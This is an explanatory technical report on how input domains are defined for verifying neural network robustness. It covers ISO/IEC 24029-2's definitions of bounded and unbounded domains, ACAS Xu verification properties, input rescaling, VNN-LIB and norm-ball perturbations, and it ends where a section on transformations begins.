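# Defining the input domain for neural network robustness: bounded and unbounded domains and the attributes that describe them

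## What an input domain is and why a robustness claim needs one

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another and learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. A network is robust if small or irrelevant changes to its input leave its output unchanged. To judge whether a network is robust, we need to know which inputs and which changes the claim covers. For example, a classifier that correctly labels a slightly blurred photograph may fail on a badly blurred one. The input domain is the set of possible inputs that a claim about a network covers.

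Defining the input domain became pressing once engineers tried to prove robustness mathematically as well as test for it. ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is an international standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It covers formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for stating what a system should do and proving that it does so. According to the standard, statistical analysis can demonstrate that a network maintains its performance under varying conditions, but proving this requires some form of formal analysis.

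### A claim about every input in a set

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) treats a network as a function f from lists of n real numbers to lists of m real numbers. Its smallest example, f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1), maps one number to one number. An image classifier is a larger function of the same kind, which maps pixel intensities to one probability for each class. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability.

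For an ordinary program, the ideal is to prove functional correctness, which means that the program faithfully computes some mathematical function. Alan Turing proved this in 1949 for a routine that computes factorials. Albarghouthi considers the ideal unrealistic for neural networks, because nobody can write down a mathematical definition of "a picture of a cat" or "a correct translation into Hindi"; if anybody could, there would be little reason to train a network for the job. One can still prove narrower properties, and he identifies robustness as the most studied of these. Robustness is generic because one can state it without defining a cat, by naming the changes to the input that should not affect the output.

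A robustness specification then has this form:

> For every x in D, the output f(x) meets condition P.

D is the input domain and P is the condition on the outputs. The same network can satisfy P on one domain and violate it on another. For example, if P is "the output is at most 3", Albarghouthi's toy network satisfies it when D is the interval from −1 to 1, where the largest output is f(1) = 3. It violates P when D is extended to the interval from −1 to 2, since f(2) = 5. Over the whole real line, the network's output has no upper bound. Some conditions, such as "the output is never negative", do hold for this network on every real input, but a claim about unrestricted inputs still has a domain, which is the set of all possible inputs.

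ISO/IEC requires every stability criterion to include a domain. A stability criterion is the rule for judging whether a network's output stays the same while its inputs vary, and it must state at least the space of input values, the space of output values and the expected stability property. The criterion has to hold across the domain, so good results on the training or validation data are not enough to show that it does. Anyone who uses a criterion to compare two networks must use the same domain, task and objective for both; otherwise one could do better only because its inputs were easier. ISO/IEC also allows for treating D as the unknown and looking for the largest domain on which the output stays stable.

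### Proof, counterexample or no answer

Formal verification, as ISO/IEC describes it, starts from a precise model of the system and a mathematical statement of the requirement. A program called a verifier then checks whether the system meets the requirement and returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

The standard's example is a classifier that has labelled a particular image "car". The question is whether the network outputs a different label if somebody modifies the value of an arbitrary pixel. For a given network and image, the claim that the label stays the same is either true or false. The published wording is slightly unclear about how far the pixel may change. The draft that went out for comment, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022), was clearer, because its question was whether the label can change "if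 we arbitrarily modify the value". So D is the set of all images that differ from the original in at most one pixel, which can take any value the image format allows, and P is "the label is car".

D is large even though only one pixel may change. In a colour image with 8 bits each for red, green and blue, one pixel can take 256³ values, or about 16.8 million. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so D contains about 842 billion images. If two pixels may change, the number rises to roughly 3.5 × 10²³, which is too many to run through the network one at a time. Verifiers therefore analyse the set as a whole. One family of techniques in Albarghouthi's book in effect executes the network on an infinite set of inputs at once and shows that all of them satisfy the property.

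If the verifier returns a proof, the network gives the same label to every image in D, including those nobody has looked at. The proof does not cover images with two altered pixels or establish that the picture shows a car. If the network had mistaken a van for a car, the proof would only show that it makes the same mistake on every image in D. This is why ISO/IEC notes that a stability criterion relies on prior information about the expected output.

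A counterexample is an image in D that the network labels differently. Anyone can check it by running the network once, and a single counterexample makes the specification false, even if the other 842 billion images satisfy it.

An inconclusive result means that the verifier stopped without determining whether the specification is true or false. This happens because exact reasoning about large networks takes a lot of computation (ISO/IEC acknowledges that formal methods can have problems of scale), and because methods that need less computation use approximations that may be too coarse to decide the case. Such a result should not count for or against the network.

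### How attributes describe a domain

In the pixel example, D is easy to describe as the set of images that differ from the original in at most one pixel. Most domains of practical interest can't be described this simply, so someone has to specify what determines whether an input belongs. ISO/IEC does this with attributes. Clause 3.1 defines a domain as a "set of possible inputs to a neural network characterized by attributes of the environment". Clause 3.2 defines an attribute as a property or characteristic of an object that a person or machine can distinguish by quantity or quality. Examples include the maximum length of a sentence and the size of a face in a photograph.

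The face example shows how hard it is to write a domain down. ISO/IEC lists several things that the requirements for capturing faces can rely on. Faces measure at least 40 by 40 pixels, and detection typically needs more than 70% of the face to be visible. Both are tests that an image passes or fails. But the list also includes half-profile faces, which the system detects less accurately, and a camera angle beyond which performance degrades (above 30 degrees or below 20 degrees from straight on). These items describe performance and don't fix where the domain ends, so it's unclear whether a face at 35 degrees is in D, with worse results expected, or outside it. A person reading the requirements can tolerate this vagueness, but a verifier can't, because "for every x in D" has no definite meaning until each x is either in or out.

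The definition also contains a small tension, because the attributes in clause 3.1 belong to the environment, whereas a network only receives data. ISO/IEC connects the two in clause 5.2 by describing an agent that senses its environment and acts on it to reach a goal. A neural network is one type of agent, and with current technology it can reach its goal only on appropriate inputs. The domain records which inputs those are. The same clause also covers "data attributes" that are essential to the goal. Some of these are numbers, such as the intensity of a pixel or the amplitude of an audio signal, while others, such as the words in a sentence or the edges in a graph, need not be. A developer can also vary attributes to produce a new member of the domain from an existing one, for example by rotating an image slightly.

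### What the standard requires and what it recommends

ISO/IEC rests the concept of domain on three "pillars", also in clause 5.2:

- A domain *shall* have a set of clearly defined attributes that determine it.
- The specification of the domain *should* be sufficient for the system to carry out its task or tasks as intended.
- The training data *should* be representative of the data that one expects in use.

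In the language of ISO and IEC standards "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Only the clear attributes are compulsory.

ISO/IEC's draft, which was put to a vote from July to October 2022, said that "to be of practical use, a domain needs to be determined by" clearly defined attributes. This is closer to advice than the published wording. The published version also adds that the domain contains bounded objects, meaning objects that a finite number of attributes can represent. The two recommendations are the same in both versions.

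Neither text gives a reason for the difference in strength, but there is a fair case for it. Without clear attributes, nobody can tell whether a given input belongs to D, so the specification has no definite content to prove. A domain that is too narrow for the task still permits a valid proof, but the proof covers less than the user needs. Unrepresentative training data make the network more likely to break the specification or to give a stable but wrong answer, but they can't invalidate a correct proof, because the proof depends only on f and D and not on how f was produced.

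The one requirement does not stop a developer from proving robustness over a domain with clear attributes and then using the network on inputs outside it, and only the recommendations address this problem.

### Local and global robustness

For ISO/IEC, the inputs in D come from conditions that change in use, either naturally or because an adversary changes them. Two scans of the same patient are never identical, since the patient lies a little differently, the light in the room changes, or post-processing adds random noise. A self-driving car meets changing weather, pollution and light. ISO/IEC wrote in its draft that such variations are typically not expected to change the network's output, which states a condition P informally. The published sentence has "robustness" instead of "output", which makes it harder to see what one would verify. Since nobody can write "weather" as a formula over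 pixels, engineers verify the network against a proxy, such as a limited change in brightness.

The usual way to do this is to start from one known input. A property of this sort is local. In ISO/IEC's example, the network has correctly classified an image from the test data as a car, and the property is that every image one gets by rotating the original within 5 degrees is also classified as a car. If R(θ) stands for the original image after a rotation through θ degrees, then

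> D = { R(θ) : −5 ≤ θ ≤ 5 }, and P is "the label is car".

A single number describes this whole domain, even though an image may have tens of thousands of pixels. This makes local properties easy to specify, which is why, according to ISO/IEC, people verify them more often than global ones. However, each guarantee covers only the domain around one image. A developer who verifies the rotation property for 10,000 test images has a separate guarantee for each of those small domains, but no guarantee about the next photograph the camera takes.

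Global robustness properties are guarantees over all possible inputs. Enlarging D is not enough to turn a local property into a global one. If D were the set of all valid images, the condition "the label is car" would hold only for a network that labels every valid image a car. A global property needs a condition that makes sense for every input in the set, and a definition of the set itself.

Specifying the domain is feasible for some networks. ISO/IEC's example is a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Each of its input features is a meaningful quantity, such as the distance to the other aircraft or its speed. An engineer knows which distances and speeds can occur, and can specify a domain that covers the expected flight conditions by writing down a valid range for each. Conditions are also easy to state in terms of these quantities. Albarghouthi mentions the rule that if an intruding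 aircraft approaches from the left, the network should decide to turn right. In the form used above, D is the set of valid inputs with an intruder coming from the left, and P is "turn right".

This doesn't work with images. A pixel's intensity also has a valid range, from 0 to 255 in an 8-bit channel, but a value of 140 at row 12, column 80 has no meaning by itself. If every pixel may take any value in its range, D consists almost entirely of images that look like television static, and nobody cares what the network outputs for those. We would like to define D as "all photographs of roads", but no list of ranges for individual pixels picks out that set. ISO/IEC says only that meaningful input values are "more challenging" to define where individual features have no meaning, which understates the difficulty.

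### One word with several meanings

"Domain" is an awkward term because engineers and standards writers use it to mean several things. In clause 5.2 of the standard it means a set of inputs, but in the phrase "popular domains of application" it means whole fields such as vision, speech processing and robotics. The committee responsible, the joint ISO/IEC subcommittee on artificial intelligence (SC 42), is aware of the problem. ISO's *Terminology and concepts for domain engineering of AI systems*, a form proposing a new project on the subject, lists "domain" as a term that does not necessarily have the same meaning across SC 42 documents. It also lists related terms that people confuse with one another, including intended use, data domain, operational domain, operating conditions and design envelope.

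"Robust within its domain" could refer to any of several things. On an ordinary reading, the intended use of a network that checks photographs in a passport booth is to accept or reject passport photographs. Its operating conditions include the lamp in the booth and the distance from the seat to the lens. The data domain concerns the photographs the network learned from, and the design envelope concerns the limits its makers meant it to work within. The input domain of a robustness proof is a set of arrays of pixel values. A toddler's photograph belongs to the intended use even if the training data contain no toddlers, and it may or may not lie in the set that the verifier examined.

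The project, now numbered ISO/IEC TS 25566, aims to clarify the terms in a technical specification. The outline with ISO's proposal form has separate entries for the intended domain of use and the operational, specification, design, testing and data domains, among others, followed by chapters on describing a domain and on its life cycle. The proposers were partly motivated by regulation. They expected clearer terms to help with rules on robustness, data governance and human oversight, and called the work especially relevant to the European Union because of its AI regulation.

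Progress has been slow. According to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry, *Terminology and concepts for domain engineering of AI systems* (ISS, 2025), the project entered the work programme on 29 April 2025. The plan called for a working draft by September 2025, a committee draft by December 2025 and publication by December 2026. ISO's catalogue of SC 42 projects still lists it at stage 20.00, which is for newly registered projects, and ISO (2026) did not include it among the committee drafts registered in July 2026, so publication by the end of the year looks unlikely.

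## What "bounded" and "unbounded" mean

Like "domain", "bounded" can be confusing because its meaning in the standard differs from its usual meaning in mathematics. In clause 3.3, ISO/IEC defines a bounded domain as a "set containing a finite number of objects". An unbounded domain contains infinitely many. Whether a domain is bounded therefore depends only on how many members it has, not on how large they are or how far apart they lie.

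ISO/IEC also calls single inputs bounded or unbounded. Under clause 3.4, a finite number of attributes can represent a bounded object, while an unbounded object needs infinitely many. The clause has no examples, but sound illustrates the difference. The air pressure at a microphone has a value at every instant, so a complete description of one second of sound would need infinitely many values. A recorder that measures the pressure 16,000 times a second reduces that second to a list of 16,000 numbers, which is a bounded object.

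A domain can be unbounded even if all its members are bounded. For example, there are infinitely many whole numbers, but we can write each one with finitely many digits. A twelve-word sentence is also a bounded object, because twelve attributes (one for the word in each position) describe it completely, however many other sentences there are. ISO/IEC states in a note to clause 3.1 that an attribute describes a bounded object "even though the domain can be unbounded".

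The note in ISO/IEC's 2022 draft said that the number of objects in an unbounded domain "can be infinite", whereas the published note says "is infinite". The draft wording allowed a finite domain to count as unbounded, perhaps because its size is unknown. For example, people will only ever type finitely many sentences into a particular chatbot, though nobody knows how many. Under the published text, the set of those sentences is a bounded domain, so "unbounded" can't mean "of unknown size".

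### The mathematical sense

In mathematics, a set is bounded if the distance between its members never exceeds some finite limit. The interval of real numbers from 0 to 1 is bounded because no two of its members are more than 1 apart. But it has infinitely many members, so it is an unbounded domain under a literal reading of clause 3.3. In this report, "bounded domain" has ISO/IEC's meaning, and a numerical domain is "bounded in range" if all its values lie between finite lower and upper limits. Every finite set of numbers is bounded in range, but so are some infinite sets, such as this interval.

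Under the literal reading, one of the standard's own examples, a photograph of a car rotated by any angle within 5 degrees, can have an unbounded domain even though the angle is limited. There are infinitely many such angles, so if pixel values can be any real number in their range, there are generally infinitely many rotated images too. Clause 5.2 also recommends that "attributes should be bounded in the robustness specification", but the standard doesn't define a bounded attribute. The sensible reading is that the attribute's values have limits, as the angle does here. If "bounded" meant that an attribute may take only finitely many values, the rotation example would go against the recommendation.

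Computers, however, can't store every real number. The common 32-bit floating-point format uses 1 binary digit for the sign, 8 for the exponent, which sets the scale, and 23 for the fraction. Numbers from 0 up to but not including 1 have 127 possible exponents, each with 2²³ = 8,388,608 possible fractions. Including 1 itself, that makes 127 × 8,388,608 + 1 = 1,065,353,217 values. The interval from 0 to 1 is therefore finite on a computer and counts as a bounded domain.

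The format has only 2³² bit patterns (about 4.3 billion), so a network that takes a fixed number of inputs in this format has a finite set of possible inputs. For such a network, whether a domain is bounded depends on whether we describe the inputs as real numbers or as the numbers a computer stores. Albarghouthi defines a network using real numbers, but a running program rounds them, so its behavior can differ slightly from what a proof based on that definition establishes.

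If inputs can grow without limit, as when a sentence may have any number of words, there are infinitely many possible inputs, even with limited precision.

### Counting images and texts

ISO/IEC's example of a bounded domain is the set of all valid 8-bit colour images with n pixels. Since each pixel can take 256³ values independently of the others, the number of images is

> (256³)ⁿ = 256^(3n).

There are about 281 trillion possible two-pixel images. For the 224 by 224 images in the earlier example, the count has 362,508 digits.

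The formula is easy to misread because copying the standard as plain text removes the superscript and leaves "2563 × n". A reader who restores only the 3 as an exponent gets 256³ × n. For a 224 by 224 image, that is almost exactly the size of the earlier one-pixel domain and a tiny fraction of the size of the set ISO/IEC describes.

This domain is finite only because n is fixed. If a network accepted images of any size, there would be infinitely many.

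Texts work the same way. Suppose a vocabulary has V words and a text may have at most L of them. There are V texts of one word, V² of two words and V^k of k words, so the total is

> V + V² + … + V^L.

For a vocabulary of 30,000 words and a limit of 20, this comes to about 3.5 × 10⁸⁹. Only about one in 30,000 of these texts has fewer than 20 words. Nearly all of them are gibberish, such as "the" repeated 20 times, so the number of valid English sentences within the limit is much smaller. That number is also finite.

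A finite domain can still be far too large to check one member at a time. A computer that ran a billion texts through the network every second would take about 10⁷³ years to check this one. If a network has only one input, a program that runs it a million times a second could try every 32-bit number from 0 to 1 in about 18 minutes. With two inputs there are about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ pairs, and the same program would take about 36,000 years.

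Verification can be easy even on an infinite domain. The output of Albarghouthi's toy network never decreases as x grows, so on the real interval from −1 to 1 it is largest at x = 1. Evaluating the network at that one point gives its maximum output over infinitely many inputs. Structure in the network and the domain makes verification feasible by letting us reason about many inputs together, and we can't tell from the number of inputs whether that structure exists.

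### The standard's two language examples

The ISO/IEC examples about language in clauses 3.1 and 3.3 seem to conflict. According to clause 3.1, the number of possible texts is unbounded, but "the maximum length of each sentence is always bounded". According to clause 3.3, the number of valid English sentences is infinite.

Suppose the example in clause 3.1 means that a single limit, say 500 words, applies to all sentences. If the vocabulary is finite, the formula above gives a finite number of sentences, and clause 3.3 is wrong. The number of texts could still be infinite, because a text can contain any number of sentences ("It rained." "It rained. It rained." and so on), but clause 3.3 is about sentences.

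To reconcile the examples we have to separate two claims:

> For every sentence there is a number L such that the sentence has at most L words.

> There is a number L such that every sentence has at most L words.

The order of "every" and "there is" changes the meaning. When "for every sentence" comes first, L can be different for each sentence, so the claim is only that each sentence comes to an end. Starting with "there is a number L" instead sets one limit for all of them. The whole numbers again show the difference, since each is finite but none is the largest.

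*Entropy, Thermodynamics and the Geometrization of the Language Model* (2024) uses a definition of this kind. It defines S₁ as the set of one-word sentences, S₂ as the set of two-word sentences, and so on, and the set of all sentences as the union of these sets. If the vocabulary is finite, each Sₙ is a bounded domain. The union is unbounded because its sentences can be arbitrarily long, although each one has a finite length.

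Both examples can stand if ISO/IEC meant only that each sentence ends. But ISO/IEC then concludes in clause 3.1 that an attribute describing the domain "can therefore be the maximum length allowed for each sentence". That doesn't follow, because a maximum length requires a limit common to all sentences. The word "allowed" suggests that whoever specifies the domain sets this limit.

A domain of texts is still unbounded if only sentence length is limited. Even if each sentence can have at most 20 words, a text can have any number of sentences. To get a finite domain, the person specifying it must also limit the number of sentences or the total length of the text.

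### Does English have infinitely many sentences?

ISO/IEC states as settled fact that English has infinitely many valid sentences. Most linguists would agree, but some have challenged the arguments for it.

Kornai (2014), in *Resolving the Infinitude Controversy*, traces the usual view, that for any English expression there is a longer one, to the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1957 work. The reason is that some ways of lengthening an English sentence can be repeated on the result. In Kornai's example, "grandfather was a true pioneer" becomes "great-grandfather was a true pioneer", then "great-great-grandfather was a true pioneer", and each sentence means something different. Clauses can also nest, as in "the mouse that the cat that the dog chased caught escaped". *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) treats such sentences as grammatical at any depth, but accepts that the nesting is never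 very deep in everyday speech.

Everything that people have ever said or written is finite, but defenders of infinitude reply that a finite sample can come from an infinite population. Large collections of text also show no natural cut-off in sentence length. Kornai found a readable sentence of 334 words in the first 52,000 sentences of the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English whose sentences average 18 words. That sentence rules out a common limit of 300 words, but not one of a million. *One Model for the Learning of Language* (2017) raises the same difficulty for learners, since it is not obvious what finite data could convince somebody that a language is infinite.

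Chomsky also argued from simplicity. Huybregts (2019), in *Infinite Generation of Language Unreachable From a Stepwise Approach*, illustrates the argument with a language whose only symbol is "a" and whose sentences are a, aa, aaa and so on. Two rules generate all of them: write an "a" and continue, or write an "a" and stop. If the longest sentence has five symbols, his grammar needs nine rules, and even a plain list of the sentences has five entries. Huybregts concludes that infinite generation should be the default and that any limit is an arbitrary stipulation that needs explaining.

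This is a good reason to write grammars without a limit, but it is weaker evidence about English itself. Kornai shows that simplicity can also favour a limit. A rule that lets adjectives pile up correctly allows "big white dog", but a similar rule for words like "every" and "some" allows "every some dog", which the grammar then needs a special device to exclude.

Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz made the best-known challenge in "Recursion and the Infinitude Claim" (2010). Nefdt (2024), in *Pullum's philosophy of linguistics*, explains their objection by comparing sentences with whole numbers. We can prove that there are infinitely many whole numbers because every number has a successor and no two numbers share one. The same proof for English would require assuming that every sentence has a longer successor in the language. But that is the claim that there is no longest sentence, so we would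 be assuming what we set out to prove. The same objection applies to Huybregts, who takes as a premise that there is no longest sentence.

Pullum and Scholz also reject the idea that a rule that can apply to its own output must produce infinitely many sentences. Nefdt describes their counterexample, a small grammar with such a rule whose vocabulary allows the rule to apply only once. Huybregts accepts that this can happen and gives his own grammar that yields only "emerge behind curtains" and "emerge from behind curtains". But he concludes that we should distinguish the procedure in a speaker's mind from the sentences it produces. He considers the procedure unlimited even where other factors restrict its output.

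Pullum and Scholz favour grammars that state conditions on individual sentences, for example that the subject comes before the predicate. Such conditions hold whether the number of sentences is finite or infinite, so the grammarian need not decide which it is. Pullum and Scholz do not conclude that English is finite, but Luuk and Luuk (2012), in *Natural language*, deny that language is infinite. They argue that iteration, a simpler process than recursion, is enough to explain how people use language and arithmetic.

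Langendoen (2010), in *Just how big are natural languages?*, replied to Pullum and Scholz in the same volume and largely accepted their criticism. He argues that we have direct evidence for a finite set of sentences, that our grammars project an infinite set from it, and that the language lies somewhere between the two. A grammar without a limit therefore doesn't show that the language has no limit. Langendoen suggests asking what speakers need to be able to say, and allows that the answer may differ between languages. He imagines a community that needs only k simple statements and the words "not", "and" and "or". The smallest language with a sentence for every logically distinct combination has 2^(2^k) sentences. That is about 4.3 billion for five simple statements and 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ for ten, so even modest needs can produce an enormous finite language.

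Some linguists even dispute that every sentence ends. Langendoen and Paul Postal argued in 1984 that a language can contain sentences that join infinitely many clauses with "and". Such a sentence would be unbounded in ISO/IEC's terms, since no finite list of words could represent it. Hart concluded in *A Critique of 'On the Vastness of Natural Languages'* that their argument fails as mathematics. Langendoen acknowledged in 2010 that few linguists had accepted the argument and that nobody had identified a convincing need for such sentences.

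### The limit is a choice

Specifying an input domain doesn't require resolving this dispute. The set of *all finite sequences of words from a given vocabulary* is infinite by definition, whatever one believes about English, and would have been a better example of an unbounded domain for ISO/IEC to use.

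## Domains described by numbers: ranges, distances and transformations

Engineers usually limit a numerical domain by giving a range for each input, setting a maximum distance from one example, or restricting the size of a transformation such as a rotation.

### A range for every input

If a network takes n numbers, a range for each of them gives the domain

> D = { x : lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i from 1 to n },

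where lᵢ and uᵢ are the lower and upper limits of input i. Geometrically this is a box, since each input can take any value in its range whatever the others do. Ranges work well when each input means something by itself, as in the aircraft networks that ISO/IEC mentions.

The best-known networks of that kind come from ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its original lookup table needs more than 2 GB of memory, and researchers explored replacing it with 45 small networks that need less than 3 MB in total. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) wanted proofs about these networks because even 1.5 million simulated encounters could not rule out bad advice for the untested inputs between them.

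The advice depends on seven quantities. Two of them take only a few values: the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). There is one network for each of the 45 combinations. The remaining five quantities are the inputs to every network, and MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks* gives these limits for them:

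| Input | Unit | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ, distance to the intruder | feet | 0 | 60,760 |
| θ, direction of the intruder relative to own heading | radians | −π | π |
| ψ, heading of the intruder relative to own heading | radians | −π | π |
| v_own, own speed | feet per second | 100 | 1,200 |
| v_int, speed of the intruder | feet per second | 0 | 1,200 |

Each network gives a score to "clear of conflict" and to weak and strong turns in either direction, and the lowest score wins. Katz and colleagues wrote out ten properties. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft:

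> For every input with 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

The last three inputs have only a lower limit here, so their upper limits come from the table. Katz and colleagues proved the property for 42 networks in just under eight hours of computing. They left out the three networks for cases where the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds remained, presumably because no turn is needed yet. The latest annual contest for verifiers applies property 3 to all 45 networks, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Two results for "property 3" can therefore cover different situations, even with the same five ranges.

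The range for ψ also excludes some intruders that the description seems to include. The angles −π and π are the same direction, so an intruder with ψ = −3.12 is flying almost straight at the aircraft, just like one with ψ = 3.12. Only the second is in D, because a single range can't wrap around from π to −π. Property 6 avoids a similar problem by letting θ lie in either of two ranges, one on the left and one on the right, which makes the domain a union of two boxes.

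Property 3 covers only about one part in 40 million of the volume that the table allows. Property 7, which requires that the network never advise a strong turn when vertical separation is large, covers practically all of it. Katz and colleagues' attempt to check property 7 timed out, which they attributed to the large domain and the particular network.

### From feet and radians to network inputs

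Property 1 concerns a distant, slow intruder, and its domain starts at a distance of 55,947.691 feet. The reason for this odd number becomes clear from the way in which engineers prepare inputs. Networks perform best on numbers of similar size, so a program first rescales each input x to

> z = (x − μ) / σ,

where μ is an offset and σ a scale. For distance, MathWorks gives μ = 19,791.091 and σ = 60,261, and 55,947.691 feet becomes exactly 0.6. The other two limits in property 1, an own speed of at least 1,145 feet per second and an intruder's speed of at most 60, become 0.45 and −0.45. Somebody probably chose round numbers for the rescaled inputs and then converted them back.

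There are two versions of the ACAS Xu networks. One takes inputs in feet, radians and feet per second, while the version used in the competition takes rescaled numbers. In the competition version, the distances in property 3 run from −0.3035 to −0.2986, and both speeds run from 0.3 to 0.5. An engineer who forgot to rescale and entered the distances in feet, as 1,500 to 1,800, would be testing the network on an intruder 17,000 to 20,500 miles away.

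The engineer could easily make a subtler mistake by assuming that μ is the midpoint of the full distance range and σ is its width, as they are for the other four inputs. Then μ would be 30,380 and σ would be 60,760, giving limits of −0.4753 and −0.4704. These look reasonable next to speeds that run from −0.5 to 0.5, but under the network's actual scaling they correspond to distances between −8,852 and −8,554 feet. A verifier could return a valid proof for these limits, but the proof would not cover any possible encounter.

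Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call the general problem the embedding gap. People state requirements in terms of objects and units they understand, but verifiers work on lists of real numbers. If e is the function that prepares an input, f the network and u the function that interprets its output, the whole system computes u(f(e(x))). To show that a requirement holds over a domain D, the verifier must prove a property of f on e(D), the set of prepared inputs from D. If the engineer gives the verifier a larger set that contains e(D), a proof still covers D, but some counterexamples may not correspond to any input in D. If the set is too small or in the wrong place, the proof misses part or all of D.

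Discrete inputs are often represented by a continuous range that includes values they can't take. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a "Yes" or "No" answer encoded as 0 or 1. A specification can allow only these two values, but each such alternative greatly increases the computation needed for verification, so people usually allow the whole range from 0 to 1. The verifier then also checks values such as 0.97, which correspond to neither answer. Similarly, if an 8-bit pixel intensity may change by up to two steps in either direction, it has at most five possible values, but a verifier that works with real numbers also checks everything in between.

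One remedy is to include e in the specification. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, demonstrate this with a car that has to stay on a road 6 metres wide in a changing crosswind. The car's sensor can be wrong by up to 0.25 metres, so while the car is on the road, a reading is at most 3.25 metres from the centre. The engineer specifies the domain as −3.25 to 3.25 metres, along with the rescaling, (x + 4)/8. The compiler for Vehicle, a specification language, then calculates that the network's inputs run from 0.09375 to 0.90625. An expert on cars can check the limits in metres without knowing about neural networks.

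*Vancomycert* (2026) applies Vehicle to a drug delivery system. Its specification has separate types for patients' actual values and the rescaled values, which are computed using offsets and scales taken from the data. An explicit conversion between the two is particularly useful here because retraining on new data can change the offsets. The same patients would then correspond to different network inputs, and limits entered by hand would be out of date. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, raise the same concern about transformations applied while a system is running, because neither the network file nor the usual specification format records them.

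### How a verifier receives the ranges

That format is VNN-LIB, which the competition uses. In version 1.0, names beginning with X stand for inputs and names beginning with Y for outputs. The limits on distance in property 3 would look like this:

```
(assert (and (<= -0.3035 X0) (<= X0 -0.2986)))
```

The file describes a counterexample, so it would also require the score for "clear of conflict" to be no higher than any other score. If no input meets all the conditions, the property holds. An image needs a line like this for every pixel. Cordeiro and colleagues show a robustness specification that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

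Version 1.0 could not express whether X0 was a real number or a number that a computer can store. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) requires each file to declare a type for each input, such as 32-bit floating point, and defines a type by the set of values it represents. The declared type also determines whether a box is a bounded domain in ISO/IEC's sense.

Rounding can also enlarge a domain by accident. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples whose inputs fell outside the limits by up to a small tolerance, to allow for differences in arithmetic. Albarghouthi's toy network, f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1), has an output of at most 3 when x is between −1 and 1. With a tolerance of 0.0001, x = 1.0001 would count as an input and produce 3.0002. One tool could prove that the output is at most 3 and another could "refute" it, and both would get credit. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues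 required inputs to meet the limits exactly. They kept a tolerance of 0.0001 for outputs, but a counterexample that depends on it can no longer count against a tool that reports a proof.

### A distance from one example

Ranges for individual pixels can't pick out photographs of roads, so people who verify image classifiers usually start from one photograph and allow small changes to it. If x is the original and ε the largest permitted distance, the domain is the norm ball

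> D = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε }.

The double bars stand for a measure of distance. The most common choice in the competition is the L∞ distance, which is the largest change in any single input. Its "ball" is a box in which every range has width 2ε. Another choice is L2, the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The same ε gives very different domains under the two distances. On an image of 784 pixels, an L∞ ball with ε = 0.1 allows every pixel to change by 0.1 at once. The L2 distance between that changed image and the original is 2.8, and an L2 ball with ε = 0.1 allows a uniform change of at most about 0.0036 per pixel.

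Specifications usually also require each intensity to stay between 0 and 1, so with ε = 0.05, a pixel with intensity 0.98 can range from 0.93 to 1.

A distance also depends on the units, which are the same for all pixels but differ among the inputs to ACAS Xu. Katz and colleagues tested L∞ balls around five points for one ACAS Xu network. Around one point, they found a counterexample at a radius of 0.05 and proved robustness at 0.025, while around another they proved robustness even at 0.1. On the competition's rescaled inputs, a radius of 0.1 would mean 6,026 feet of distance, 36 degrees of angle and 110 to 120 feet per second of speed. In the original units, it would mean about an inch of distance and 6 degrees of angle.

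The main objection to norm balls is that few real changes fit them. Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that anyone who studies a set of rules for attackers in a security context should give at least one convincing example of where those rules apply, preferably one with an existing system and an attacker who has a plausible motive. An L∞ ball lets the attacker change every pixel, but none by more than ε. It's hard to think of an attacker in this position. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels a lot, and somebody who uploads a doctored photograph can change any pixel by any amount.

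L∞ balls also describe natural changes poorly. If a camera moves slightly and a picture of black letters on white paper shifts by one pixel, some pixels along the edges of the letters change from 0 to 1. The L∞ distance between the two pictures is then 1, the largest possible between valid images, so a ball large enough to include the shifted picture would include every possible image. A small ball consists mostly of images with faint noise that no movement or change of light would produce.

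Norm balls are still useful because, as Alberti and colleagues point out, local robustness remains well defined for images and text, where a full specification is often impractical. Anyone can construct the same ball from an image and a value of ε, so results can be compared across verifiers and networks. The requirement is also modest when ε is small. A network has a problem if its answer changes when each intensity moves by one or two steps out of 255, whether or not an attacker would ever make that change.

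Networks often can't be shown to meet even this requirement. Ladner and colleagues report results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, for networks trained specifically to make proofs possible. With ε = 2/255, the network with the best result labelled 83.54% of 10,000 test images correctly. Its certified accuracy, the share of images that it labelled correctly and for which there was a proof over the whole ball, was 66.04%. Another 6.58% of the cases remained undecided after 1,000 seconds each. With ε = 8/255, a network of the same design had an accuracy of 57.19% and a certified accuracy of 35.49%.

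The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Gilmer and colleagues direct their demand at research that claims to be about security, and a small ball can be a fair test of a network without representing any attacker. But this doesn't justify using a norm-ball proof as evidence about stickers, fog or a moving camera. Those cases require a description of the change itself.

### A limited transformation

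If T(x, t) is the result of applying a transformation of strength t to the original x, limiting the strength gives the domain

> D = { T(x, t) : a ≤ t ≤ b }.

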